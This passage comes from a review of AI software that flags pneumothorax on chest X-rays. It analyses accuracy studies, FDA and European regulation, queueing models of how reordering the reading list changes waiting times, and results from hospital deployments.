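The two size limits are not equivalent. Nakamura and colleagues measured the widest air pocket on a horizontal CT slice, and chose 35 mm because doctors can usually monitor a smaller pneumothorax after an injury without putting in a drain. Their "small" group also includes pneumothoraces that were invisible on the X-ray, which Hillis and colleagues' panel could not have counted. This probably explains much of the gap between 45% and 87%.

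Products differ most on small findings. Plesner and colleagues report sensitivities from 9% to 94% for small pneumothoraces and small pleural effusions, compared with 81% to 100% for larger findings. In one example, a 78-year-old man had a very faint pneumothorax at the top of the right lung. Only one of the four products found it, and only at the more sensitive of its two thresholds.

The treating doctor is more likely to overlook a small pneumothorax than a large one, though missing a small one is often less harmful. Software that reliably flags only large pneumothoraces will therefore mostly flag those that somebody is likely to notice anyway.

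The evidence on tension pneumothorax comes from Hillis and colleagues, whose software flagged all 128 tension cases as pneumothorax and labelled 121 of them (94.5%) as tension. The other seven would still have moved up the queue. The paper gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the first result because its method resamples the observed cases, which included no misses. The true miss rate could still be about 2% to 3%.

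All 128 had air at least 2 cm wide. The team also found most of its tension cases by searching reports for the words "tension pneumothorax", so the reporting radiologists had already recognised them. The study therefore can't show how often the software would catch a case that a radiologist missed. The separate tension alert was falsely triggered by about 40 of the 857 X-rays without tension. That rate might be lower in ordinary use, because 307 of those X-rays showed a pneumothorax without tension, the finding most easily confused with a tension pneumothorax.

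### Supine and portable X-rays

For patients who cannot stand, a radiographer usually brings a portable machine to the bed and takes the X-ray from front to back. Since people find pneumothorax harder to see on supine X-rays, one would expect software to miss more cases on them too. Hillis and colleagues found the opposite:

| Position | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 93.1% | 94.6% |
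| Supine | 96.6% | 86.7% |

The higher supine sensitivity is probably misleading. Tension cases, which the software never missed, made up 41% of the supine pneumothoraces and 24% of the upright ones. The panel also labelled the images without CT, so a pneumothorax that was invisible because the patient was lying down did not count as a miss.

The fall in specificity is easier to accept, because Plesner and colleagues also found more false alarms on front-to-back images. Another comparison by Hillis and colleagues supports it. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the software raised one false alarm in the 177 who also had a side view and about 43 in the 373 who did not. Patients who can have a side view are usually well enough to stand, so the same product would raise far fewer false alarms in a clinic for walking patients than in an intensive care unit.

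Nakamura and colleagues' sensitivity of 61% is a better estimate for supine patients because CT also reveals pneumothoraces that can't be seen on the X-ray. It is higher than the 47% that Cochrane found for human readers of supine X-rays, though the patients differed. The software found 69.5% of pneumothoraces in the upper part of the lung but only 37.5% of those in the lower part, which is often the only place a pneumothorax is visible in supine patients. It also did worse when the patient was rotated. The team left out 22 sides of the chest in which doctors had put a drain between the X-ray and the CT scan, since the drain would have changed the amount of air. Those were probably large, recently discovered pneumothoraces, so leaving them out may have lowered the overall sensitivity.

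*Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compares an older version of Annalise's software with radiologists' reports on 1,404 injured patients, using reports of CT scans done within 24 hours as the reference standard. The software was significantly better than the radiologists at identifying pneumothorax, but worse at finding fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade. A product can therefore miss many pneumothoraces on supine X-rays and still find more than radiologists do.

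The largest set of intensive-care images comes from Cleveland, Ohio. Morton's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays* describes 12,728 consecutive X-rays analyzed by GE's Critical Care Suite. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in 'real-world' setting* reports a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97% overall, and 89% and 96% for moderate to large pneumothoraces.

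The sensitivity in Cleveland was almost the same as in Tokyo, but the Cleveland result is worse. The reference standard in Cleveland was the radiologists' reports, so the software missed 40% of the pneumothoraces that radiologists had identified, whereas some of the 39% that CXR-AID missed in Tokyo may have been invisible on the X-ray.

### Drains, skin folds and false alarms

Products can also react to chest drains. In Hillis and colleagues' study, the results with and without a drain were:

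| Drain | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 98.6% | 46.8% | 0.931 |
| Absent | 92.1% | 96.2% | 0.982 |

Only 47 of the 550 patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, but they accounted for about 25 of the 44 false alarms. Specificity was also low in patients with air under the skin (42%) and in those with air in the tissues between the lungs (pneumomediastinum; 33%, but only six patients). Hillis and colleagues suggest that the software uses these signs as evidence of a pneumothorax, or that it detects traces of one that has resolved.

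Among patients without a drain, who matter most for triage, the software still found 92% of pneumothoraces, which is more encouraging than the results of the research networks described earlier. Among patients with drains, its scores separated those with a pneumothorax from those without fairly well (AUROC 0.931), so a higher threshold for this group would remove many of the false alarms. Alternatively, a hospital could stop the software from prioritizing X-rays of patients who already have a drain, but it would then lose early warning of a blocked drain or a new pneumothorax on the other side.

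CXR-AID did not noticeably rely on drains to detect pneumothorax. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, 45% of the pneumothoraces it found had a drain, as did 42% of those it missed. Skin folds caused ten of its 19 false alarms. Large air pockets in diseased lungs caused four more, and devices outside the body, air under the skin and earlier surgery caused the rest. In Denmark, all four products mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax in a 78-year-old man. In the American test, skin folds did not lower the specificity of Annalise's software, which was 95% in patients with a skin fold and 91% in those without. A hospital therefore has to learn which mistakes its own product typically makes.

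### What US clearance for triage requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device. Hillis and colleagues list eight pneumothorax products that the FDA cleared between 2019 and mid-2022, starting with HealthPNX (clearance number K190362) and Critical Care Suite (K183182). All eight were triage devices, and Annalise's device (K213941) was the first that could also detect tension pneumothorax.

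Under the federal rule for such devices, 21 CFR 892.2080, the software may notify clinicians that an image needs early review, but it may not mark or highlight a location in the original image or remove any image from the reading queue. The hospital's usual process has to continue alongside it and remains the default for every patient. The FDA has often allowed a compressed preview with the notification, for information only and not for diagnosis.

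These limits affect what American hospitals can buy. Annalise had a function that outlines the suspected air, and in some other countries it sold a version that looks for more than 100 findings. Hillis and colleagues tested a version that reports only pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax, without an outline, and the FDA then cleared that version.

The rule requires the maker to describe the algorithm, test it on its own and show that it provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reviews the image. The maker does not have to show that patients get treatment sooner or recover better. The test data must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or images from different machines. The maker must publish the accuracy, with confidence intervals, in the product's labelling and warn of situations in which the software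 may fail.

The rule sets no minimum accuracy. Hillis and colleagues required an AUROC above 0.95, which they describe as a recognised FDA benchmark, and also mention benchmarks of 80% for sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, a product with exactly 80% for both would raise about 25 false alarms for each correct flag. A product could also meet the benchmarks overall but miss them in an important group, as Annalise's did for specificity in patients with drains.

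Most of these products reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must convince the FDA that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning at least as safe and effective for the same purpose. Clearance therefore shows that a product performed acceptably in the maker's tests and may be sold for a stated use, but not that it is better than its competitors or will perform equally well at a particular hospital.

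### European and UK requirements

In the European Union, a product needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis is at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For Class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the maker's evidence before sale. The maker must also keep collecting safety and performance data after sale.

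European rules have no separate triage category that forbids marking the image. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes hChestXR, a Turkish product with Class IIa certification that draws a coloured box around the suspected finding and displays a confidence score from 1 to 100. The Arterys software in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, also Class IIa, draws a solid box for a positive finding and a dashed box for a doubtful one. A CE mark does not guarantee high sensitivity, since all nine products in the Oxford comparison had one.

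In Great Britain, the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) controls which products companies may sell, and it accepts many with a CE mark. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on whether a product is worth using. In 2023 it assessed chest X-ray software for suspected lung cancer in patients referred by GPs and called for more research before routine use. It said hospitals already using such software could continue only if a clinician also reviewed the images and the hospital evaluated the results. That advice doesn't cover pneumothorax, but NICE considers whether a product improves care enough to justify its cost, which neither a CE mark nor an FDA clearance establishes.

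### Clearances and designations in 2026

The newest American products do more than triage. Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the FDA has given 510(k) clearance to DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which helps clinicians detect and locate abnormalities, including pneumothorax, lung nodules and consolidation. Because it locates abnormalities, it does not fit the triage category. For detection aids, the FDA generally asks makers to show that readers perform better with the software than without it, which is different from testing the software alone.

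DeepHealth built the product on a foundation model, a large network that developers train on many images and then adapt to particular tasks. Hall's report doesn't give the product's sensitivity or specificity, and the training method is not evidence of either.

A breakthrough device designation is a much earlier step than clearance. The FDA grants it to products that might diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. The maker gets more contact with the agency during development and priority review of its application. To qualify, it must show a reasonable expectation of benefit, but it doesn't yet have to show that the product works. The designation doesn't allow it to sell the product.

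The Israeli company Aidoc received two FDA breakthrough device designations for chest X-rays in 2026. The triage software in Hall (2026), *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*, looks for pneumomediastinum and for collapse of a lung or one of its lobes. "Collapse" here usually means that part of the lung has lost its air, for example because an airway is blocked, so the software may not detect pneumothorax.

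*Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes the other designation, which is for software that drafts a preliminary report covering more than 100 findings. A triage test would not be enough to judge this software, because a wrong sentence in a draft could end up in the patient's report.

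## How reordering the queue changes waiting times

Moving a flagged X-ray to the front of the reading queue shortens its wait but lengthens the wait for the images it passes. As long as reading times stay the same, the average wait over all images does not change. Reordering can still help patients, because an hour's delay matters more to someone with an undetected pneumothorax than to someone with a normal X-ray. The size of the benefit depends on how long the queue is, how many images the software flags and how much longer urgent cases wait when the software misses them.

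### A queue with one reader

Queueing theory gives the average wait from a few numbers. Let λ be the average number of images that arrive per minute and S the average time it takes to read one, in minutes. The reader is then busy for a share ρ = λS of the time. Suppose that images arrive at random, that most take little time to read and a few take much longer (an exponential distribution), and that the reader always opens the oldest one. The average wait before reading begins is

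W = ρS / (1 − ρ)

The wait rises steeply as ρ, the fraction of time the reader is busy, approaches 1. If an image takes 3 minutes to read, the average wait is 3 minutes when the reader is busy 50% of the time, 12 minutes at 80%, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%.

Now suppose that software flags a share f of the images. The reader finishes the image in hand and then takes the oldest flagged one, turning to the others only when no flagged image is waiting. The two groups have different waits:

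W_flagged = ρS / (1 − fρ)

W_unflagged = ρS / [(1 − fρ)(1 − ρ)]

The share f depends on the prevalence π and the classifier's accuracy:

f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The term ρS is the average time left on the image being read when a new one arrives, counting zero if the reader is free. A flagged image waits for that image and for any flagged ones ahead of it. An unflagged image also waits for the unflagged images ahead of it and for any flagged images that arrive while it is in the queue. On average, it waits 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as a flagged image, or ten times as long when the reader is busy 90% of the time. These formulas are a special case of the one for any number of priority levels in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the FDA.

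### Who gains and who loses

A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 5.85% of images if 1% of them showed pneumothorax. The table gives the average time in minutes that images wait for a busy reader and a less busy one, assuming each image takes 3 minutes to read.

| Images | Reader busy 90% of the time | Reader busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All images, no software | 27.0 | 3.0 |
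| Flagged | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Not flagged, including missed cases | 28.5 | 3.1 |
| All pneumothoraces, flagged or missed | 5.4 | 1.7 |

The same software can look valuable at one hospital and useless at another. A flag saves 24 minutes in the busy department but only a minute and a half in the quieter one, because the whole wait there was only 3 minutes without the flag.

Out of 10,000 images in the busy department, the software flags 585, which together wait about 14,100 fewer minutes. The other 9,415 each wait 1.5 minutes longer, which adds up to the same total. About 85% of the time saved goes to the 495 false alarms, and the rest goes to the 90 correctly flagged pneumothoraces. The 10 missed pneumothoraces wait 26 minutes longer than the flagged ones, but only 1.5 minutes longer than they would have without the software, because it moves so few images ahead of them.

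If the radiologist stopped reading the current image whenever a flagged one arrived, flagged images would wait about 10 seconds on average, and the others 28.7 minutes. Interrupting saves flagged images less than 3 minutes here, and the formulas leave out the time a radiologist loses in returning to a half-read image. Mastrianni and colleagues mislabel the two-level formulas for this case as applying to a reader who does not interrupt, so a hospital that copied them would underestimate how long flagged images wait.

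Unlike reordering, extra capacity shortens the average wait for every image, including the missed cases. If a second radiologist shared the busy radiologist's workload, the average wait would fall from 27 minutes to about 46 seconds. Even reading 10% faster would cut it to 11.5 minutes. Studies that change both reading speed and order therefore can't isolate the effect of order. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), for example, even normal X-rays were reported much faster, because the software also drafted the reports and shortened the reading itself.

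### The FDA's model and a test of it

The FDA group developed its model to estimate how much time triage software saves patients who have the target disease. In Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, that patient's average wait is

sensitivity × W_flagged + (1 − sensitivity) × W_unflagged

The 5.4 minutes in the table come from this formula. The 2023 paper assumes that flags interrupt the radiologist, that images take 10 minutes to read and that 10% show the disease. With one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, a chart in the paper shows a saving of about 36 minutes. The text gives "about an hour" for nearly the same settings, but that must be a mistake, since the wait without software would be only 40 minutes. When the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, the saving is a few minutes at most. The saving is smaller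 with two radiologists than with one.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared the model's predictions with records from the University of Chicago, where software flagged CT scans that might show a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists who read these scans received a new image, of any type, every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, and took about 6 minutes to read the average image. With three radiologists on duty, each would be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% outside them. For scans with an embolism, the model predicted an average saving of 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes at other times. The records showed a saving of 22 minutes in working hours (95% confidence interval 6 to 39) and no significant saving at other times.

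The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the records did not show how many radiologists were on duty. The department usually had three or four, and with four the model would have predicted almost no time saved during working hours. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the scans because the recorded report time came before the recorded end of the scan. If adding one radiologist can reduce the saving from half an hour to almost nothing, differences in staffing may help explain why hospitals using similar software have reported conflicting results.

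### When many findings raise flags

A flag is worth less when many other images have one too. With the same busy reader, the average waits in minutes change as follows:

| Share of images flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.9 | 28.5 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 32.9 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 49.1 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 96.4 |
| 100% | 27.0 | none |

As calculated earlier, false flags alone can easily put software that checks for 14 findings in the middle of this table, where half of all images are flagged. Flagged images would still wait only 5 minutes, but an image that shows a pneumothorax and has no flag of any kind would wait 49 minutes on average, nearly twice as long as without the software.

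Ranking flagged images by urgency shortens the wait for the most urgent ones. Suppose the 6% of images flagged for pneumothorax are read first, followed by the 44% flagged for something else. The first group then waits 2.9 minutes instead of 4.9, and the second waits 5.2. The unflagged half still waits 49 minutes, because ranking changes only the order among flagged images.

Software can also delay the reading of scans that show an emergency it does not check for. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans from patients with a blocked artery or one of two kinds of bleeding. The software checked for blocked arteries and subdural bleeding, but not for subarachnoid bleeding, which the study ranked as more urgent than subdural bleeding. If each scan takes 30 minutes and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, their inputs imply that the software would add about 24 minutes to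 the two-hour wait for patients with subarachnoid bleeding. Some of these patients benefited because the subdural software wrongly flagged their scans. A chest X-ray queue has the same weakness if the software flags pneumothorax but not, for example, free air in the abdomen.

These results come from a model, and Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to check them against. They assumed that the products' errors are independent and that a patient has at most one of the diseases on each type of scan. The second assumption fits chest X-rays poorly, since a patient with a pneumothorax often has other findings, any of which could get the scan flagged if the pneumothorax is missed.

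### Three simulations with chest X-rays

Annarumma and colleagues simulated the queue of two London hospitals, Guy's and St Thomas', where X-rays waited for days. They trained a classifier on report-derived labels to sort X-rays into four levels of urgency, then applied it to 15,887 later images. The simulated queue took account of both the predicted urgency and how long each image had already waited. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* (2019) gives the average delays:

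| Urgency | Actual delay (days) | Simulated delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Urgent | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Non-urgent | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| Normal | 7.5 | 13.0 |

The delay for critical X-rays fell by three-quarters even though the classifier recognised only 65% of them. But "critical" was a broad group that, judging by the published accuracy figures, made up about 13% of the test images, far more than the share that usually show a pneumothorax.

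The reductions in waiting time also look too large to come from reordering alone. Waits fell by at least 3.5 days in each of three groups and rose by 5.5 days for normal X-rays. For these changes to balance, as they would under reordering alone, at least 39% of the X-rays would have to be normal, but the accuracy figures imply that 16% or less of the test images were. Either the later images included a much higher share of normal X-rays, or the simulated department worked faster than the real one.

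*Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* (Chang and Makary, 2024) summarises a test by Nam and colleagues of prioritisation with a classifier for ten findings. The time to a report fell from 56 to 11 minutes for critical cases, but only from 35 to 31 minutes for urgent ones. Urgent cases gain less in any ranked queue because the critical ones go ahead of them. However, if the order without software was random, both groups should have waited about equally long. Critical cases waited 21 minutes longer, which suggests that they happened to sit late in the list and so had more room to improve. Readers also spent 20.5 seconds on each X-ray with the software and 23.5 without it, so part of the saving came from faster reading.

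The third simulation, in Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, sorted X-rays by a single score for how likely they were to be abnormal, with no threshold. In a batch sorted this way, the AUROC determines how far forward the abnormal images move. If a share π of the batch is abnormal, the average share of the batch ahead of an abnormal image is

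π/2 + (1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

The first term counts the other abnormal X-rays, half of which come earlier on average, and the second counts the normal X-rays with higher scores. In a test set from India, 24% of the X-rays were abnormal and the AUROC was 0.87, so an abnormal X-ray would on average have 22% of the batch ahead of it, compared with 50% in random order.

Nabulsi and colleagues, mainly at Google, report that sorting cut the turnaround time of abnormal X-rays by 7% to 28% across six datasets. These percentages seem low, but the formula gives most of them if they are measured against the time needed to read the whole batch. Measured against the usual wait, they would be twice as large.

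Such a system can move an X-ray up the queue for an abnormality it wasn't trained to identify. But it gives a harmless-looking nodule the same priority as a pneumothorax, and Nabulsi and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences in urgency. They also assumed that every X-ray takes equally long to read. In further simulations, the benefit shrank when abnormal X-rays took longer to read than normal ones.

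### Missed cases and the maximum-wait rule

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, looked at the longest waits as well as the average ones. They modelled X-ray reporting at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, including how often X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists finished reports at each hour of the day. The model used the times of 1,408 examinations from two separate weeks, and the reporting times included breaks, phone calls and shift changes. A radiologist also labelled 600 X-rays to measure how common each finding was. Of these, 3.8% showed a pneumothorax and only 31% were normal.

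The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays, with one virtual radiologist who cleared the queue once every 24 hours. A classifier checked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with pneumothorax as the most urgent. X-rays without a flag went to the end of the queue. Baltruschat and colleagues tried two sets of thresholds. One gave a false-positive rate of 5% for every finding and missed 18% of pneumothoraces. The other missed 5% of cases of each finding but falsely flagged pneumothorax on 20% of the X-rays without one. The table gives turnaround times in minutes.

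| Order of reading | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal, average | Normal, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| Flags, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| Flags, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| Flags, few false alarms, maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

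Prioritisation more than halved the average waiting time for X-rays showing pneumothorax. Even a perfect classifier could have cut it by at most another 5 minutes, to 30 minutes, because flagged X-rays still have to wait when nobody is reading them.

The longest turnaround for a pneumothorax rose from about 15 hours to almost 20, because some missed cases were placed behind nearly everything else in the queue. Lowering the miss rate from 18% to 5% did not shorten this wait. The simulation contained roughly 38,000 pneumothoraces, so even the more sensitive setting missed about 1,900, and a single missed case can set the longest turnaround. The more sensitive setting also produced more false alarms, which put more images ahead of the missed cases.

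The maximum wait over a million images is a poor guide to the wait for a typical missed case. The flagged pneumothoraces presumably averaged at least the 30.3 minutes that a perfect classifier would have achieved. For the overall average to be 35.6 minutes, the missed ones must then have averaged about an hour or less, compared with 80 minutes when X-rays were read in order of arrival. Many of the missed cases were probably flagged for something else, since 39% of the X-rays showed a pleural effusion and half showed a foreign object.

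The patient most at risk is one whose only finding is a pneumothorax that the software misses, such as an otherwise healthy young adult with a small one. That patient's X-ray is queued with the normal ones, which waited 114 minutes on average. This average includes normal X-rays that moved up because of false flags, so the average wait for those without a flag was even longer.

Baltruschat and colleagues limit long waits with a maximum-wait rule. Once an image has waited longer than a fixed limit, it moves to the front of the queue, whatever its score. For pneumothorax, this cut the longest turnaround from 1,178 to 979 minutes and raised the average by only 3 minutes. For pleural effusion, it cut the longest turnaround from 2,144 to 1,357 minutes. The rule works even when the classifier is wrong, because it depends only on how long the image has waited.

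They conclude that the rule solves the problem of missed cases, which overstates the result a little, because the longest turnaround for pneumothorax was still 89 minutes longer than when images were read in order of arrival. A shorter limit might not help. If most images reach the limit, they all get the highest priority and the queue returns to something close to the order of arrival. A hospital therefore has to set the limit well above its ordinary wait, and revise it if that wait changes.

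The simulated classifier may also have been too accurate. Baltruschat and colleagues measured its performance for most findings on images that came mainly from outpatients, but most of the Hamburg patients were inpatients, and they expect it to do worse on those. They also gave every pneumothorax the same priority, regardless of size.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that every image starts with the same priority, but many hospitals already let urgent requests go first. Suppose doctors mark 30% of requests as urgent in the department with the busy reader. Without any software, urgent images wait about 3.7 minutes and routine ones wait 37. A flag could shorten the wait for an image showing a pneumothorax by less than a minute if the request was urgent, but by more than half an hour if it was routine. The 2023 FDA model includes emergency images that override the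 software, and the saving for the remaining images was about the same even when half of all images were emergencies. The average saving across all patients with a pneumothorax would be smaller, since many of them are probably among the urgent requests.

The simulations also leave out the treating doctor's own reading of the X-ray. If that doctor has already treated the pneumothorax, shortening a long wait for the report would not help the patient, but the simulation would still count it as a benefit. Baltruschat and colleagues point out that doctors will read X-rays themselves more often when reports take longer, and that they may overlook subtle findings.

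The single-reader formulas overstate the wait when several radiologists share one queue, because the next image goes to whoever is free first. If each radiologist is busy 90% of the time, the average wait would be about 27 minutes with one radiologist, 13 with two, and 8 with three. This also reduces the most time a flag can save. If each radiologist has a separate list, for example by body part or by ward, the single-reader figures are more accurate.

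The formulas also assume that images arrive and radiologists work at constant rates around the clock. Suppose 60 X-rays build up evenly between midnight and 8 a.m., when a radiologist starts work and reads one every 3 minutes. An X-ray taken at 6 a.m. has 45 ahead of it, so the radiologist reaches it at 10:15. If it were flagged, the radiologist would open it soon after 8, about two hours earlier. That saves much more time than in the steady queue, but the patient has still waited two hours for the radiologist to arrive. Only an alert to a doctor already on duty could shorten that wait.

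All these calculations measure waiting time only until the radiologist opens the image or finishes the report. Thompson and colleagues' 2025 study assumes that the software does not change the duration of later steps, such as moving the patient or starting treatment. If the report sits unread for an hour, the patient may lose more time than the flag saved.

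## What happened when hospitals used the flags

Studies of triage software in use range from timed readings of stored X-rays to a randomised trial of 93,326 new ones. Some of the largest time savings come from the studies with the weakest designs. Most of the studies measure the time to the radiologist's report, and only a few follow patients through to a CT scan, oxygen or a chest drain.

### Timings from outside routine care

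Zebra Medical Vision timed HealthPNX, its pneumothorax triage product, in a simulated reading queue, according to the clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics (2019). Three radiologists read 588 stored X-rays, 146 of which showed a pneumothorax, once in order of arrival and once in the order set by the software, with a break in between. The mean waiting time was 69 minutes without the software and 8 minutes with it. The software took 22 seconds to process an X-ray.

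Zebra offered this result as evidence of effective triage, and the FDA (2019) cleared the product that May. But the hour saved depends on how quickly the organisers fed X-rays into the simulated queue, which the summary does not state. A quarter of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, a far higher share than in most hospitals. The summary also gives the times as if they covered all 588 X-rays, but they probably cover only those with a pneumothorax, because reordering a queue cannot shorten its average wait. Irmici and colleagues repeat the figures as a reduction in the time to diagnosis without mentioning that the queue was simulated.

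In a study between August and December 2023, Lunit's triage software sorted 20,944 X-rays from the emergency department of Changi General Hospital in Singapore. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings* gives a median turnaround of 8.5 minutes for the software to assign a triage category and 432.1 minutes for radiologists to finish a report. These are times for different tasks, and no radiologist reported an X-ray sooner because of the difference between them.

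The 8.5-minute figure does show that the software's result is usually ready long before the report, as it must be for a flag to help. The software was also accurate enough to be useful. It recognised 82% of urgent X-rays, with a specificity of 99%. About 10% of the X-rays were urgent, so roughly nine in ten of its urgent flags were right.

### The Cleveland deployment

The Cleveland hospital whose accuracy figures appeared earlier also measured reporting times. From August 2020 to April 2021, only some of its portable X-ray machines had GE's Critical Care Suite built in. The published comparison, described by AuntMinnie, covers 12,728 X-rays from machines with the software and 14,669 from machines without it. For X-rays on which a radiologist confirmed a pneumothorax, the median reporting time was 46% shorter with the software, at 100 minutes compared with 186.

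A conference abstract from the same team, Bera (2022), *Real World Performance of a PACS Integrated Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm*, helps to explain the gain. It defines reporting time as the time from the image's arrival in the hospital archive to the start of dictation. Between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m., a trainee radiologist on call read only the X-rays that doctors had requested as urgent, and nobody read the routine ones. A flag added an X-ray to the trainee's list even if the request was routine, so flagged routine X-rays could be read overnight.

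During those hours, the median time for larger pneumothoraces was 148 minutes for flagged X-rays and 345 for routine ones. The software correctly flagged 107 larger pneumothoraces on routine requests, where a flag is most useful.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the machines with software were used only in intensive care, while the others also covered ordinary wards and the emergency department. Staff may handle X-rays differently in each setting. Among urgent requests, the median time was 44 minutes for flagged pneumothoraces and 202 minutes for the comparison group. The trainee's list already included urgent requests, so the list's new rule can't explain that gap. Either radiologists reacted to the flag itself or the groups differed in some other way.

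The saving also differs between the abstract and the later paper. Bera's abstract gives medians of 104 minutes for machines with software and 260 minutes for the others, a saving of 156 minutes, whereas the paper's figures imply a saving of 86 minutes. The median for machines with software hardly changed between the two versions, but the median for the others fell by 74 minutes. The estimate evidently depends heavily on which X-rays are used for comparison.

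Bera's comparison also leaves out the pneumothoraces that the software missed. The software flagged 1,402 of the 12,728 X-rays. Given its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 97%, this implies about 1,700 X-rays with a pneumothorax, of which it flagged about 1,000 and missed nearly 700. An average over all 1,700 would better measure the benefit to patients.

The time a flag can save also depends on how long reports usually take. The hospital studied in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used no AI, and its reports on supine X-rays took an average of 1 hour 30 minutes if there was a pneumothorax and 1 hour 40 minutes if there was not. X-rays with a pneumothorax were reported only slightly sooner, but software could have saved at most an hour and a half on them, on average.

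Bera concludes that the flagged patients received urgent treatment, but the abstract gives no treatment times. Hunter, Pierce and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool in the Detection and Management*, describe critically ill COVID-19 patients in Cleveland for whom the software helped with an urgent diagnosis. These cases show that a flag can reach the right people in time, but measuring how often it changes what happens to patients would require a comparison group.

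### Before-and-after comparisons

A regional hospital in Spain compared what doctors did after X-rays in its emergency department in August to December 2024, before it introduced AI triage, with the same months of 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026), referrals to lung specialists fell from 280 of 5,075 X-rays (5.5%) to 218 of 5,198 (4.2%). The share of X-rays followed by a chest CT hardly changed, from 5.6% to 5.4%.

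The CT figure is mildly reassuring, since false alarms could have led to many unnecessary scans. The fall in referrals is harder to interpret, because doctors may have felt confident enough to manage more patients themselves, or they may have missed some who needed a specialist. Other changes between the two years could also have contributed. The study has so far only been presented at a conference, and it includes no reporting or treatment times.

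Two British hospital services reported faster care for suspected lung cancer after introducing AI, but both reorganised the care at the same time. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. In Grampian, Scotland, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days among 68 patients with lung cancer. The service had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the process, and it cost £3.59 more per X-ray. SHTG (2024), the Scottish body that assesses health technology, called the evidence on treatment time inconclusive. In the other service, which also had a major redesign, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days.

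### The Singapore crossover study

A later study at Changi General Hospital had the same eight radiologists report the same 1,054 X-rays twice. In the first session they worked through the live queue in order of arrival, without AI. At least four weeks later they reported saved copies, which Lunit's software had sorted by urgency. They also had to use a tool that turned the software's findings into a draft report. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* gives these mean turnaround times in minutes:

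| Software's category | X-rays | First session | Second session | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 711 | 42 | 94% |
| Urgent | 442 | 926 | 79 | 91% |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 897 | 83 | 91% |
| Normal | 415 | 826 | 88 | 89% |

"Critical" meant a pneumothorax or free air in the abdomen. Turnaround fell almost as much for normal X-rays as for critical ones. If reordering had produced the gain, normal X-rays would have waited longer.

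Turnaround over all 1,054 X-rays fell by 91%. If turnaround for critical X-rays had fallen by the same percentage, their average would have dropped from 711 to about 67 minutes. It dropped to 42, so sorting accounts for about 25 of the 669 minutes saved, or 4%. The share is 6% if we instead assume that, without sorting, critical X-rays would have waited as long as the average X-ray in the second session, 82 minutes. Both figures are approximate because there were only 28 critical X-rays.

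With the drafting tool, the median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, describes a much smaller gain of 15.5% for a report-drafting model at Northwestern University in Chicago. The Singapore radiologists had seen the X-rays four weeks earlier, which may have helped them a little.

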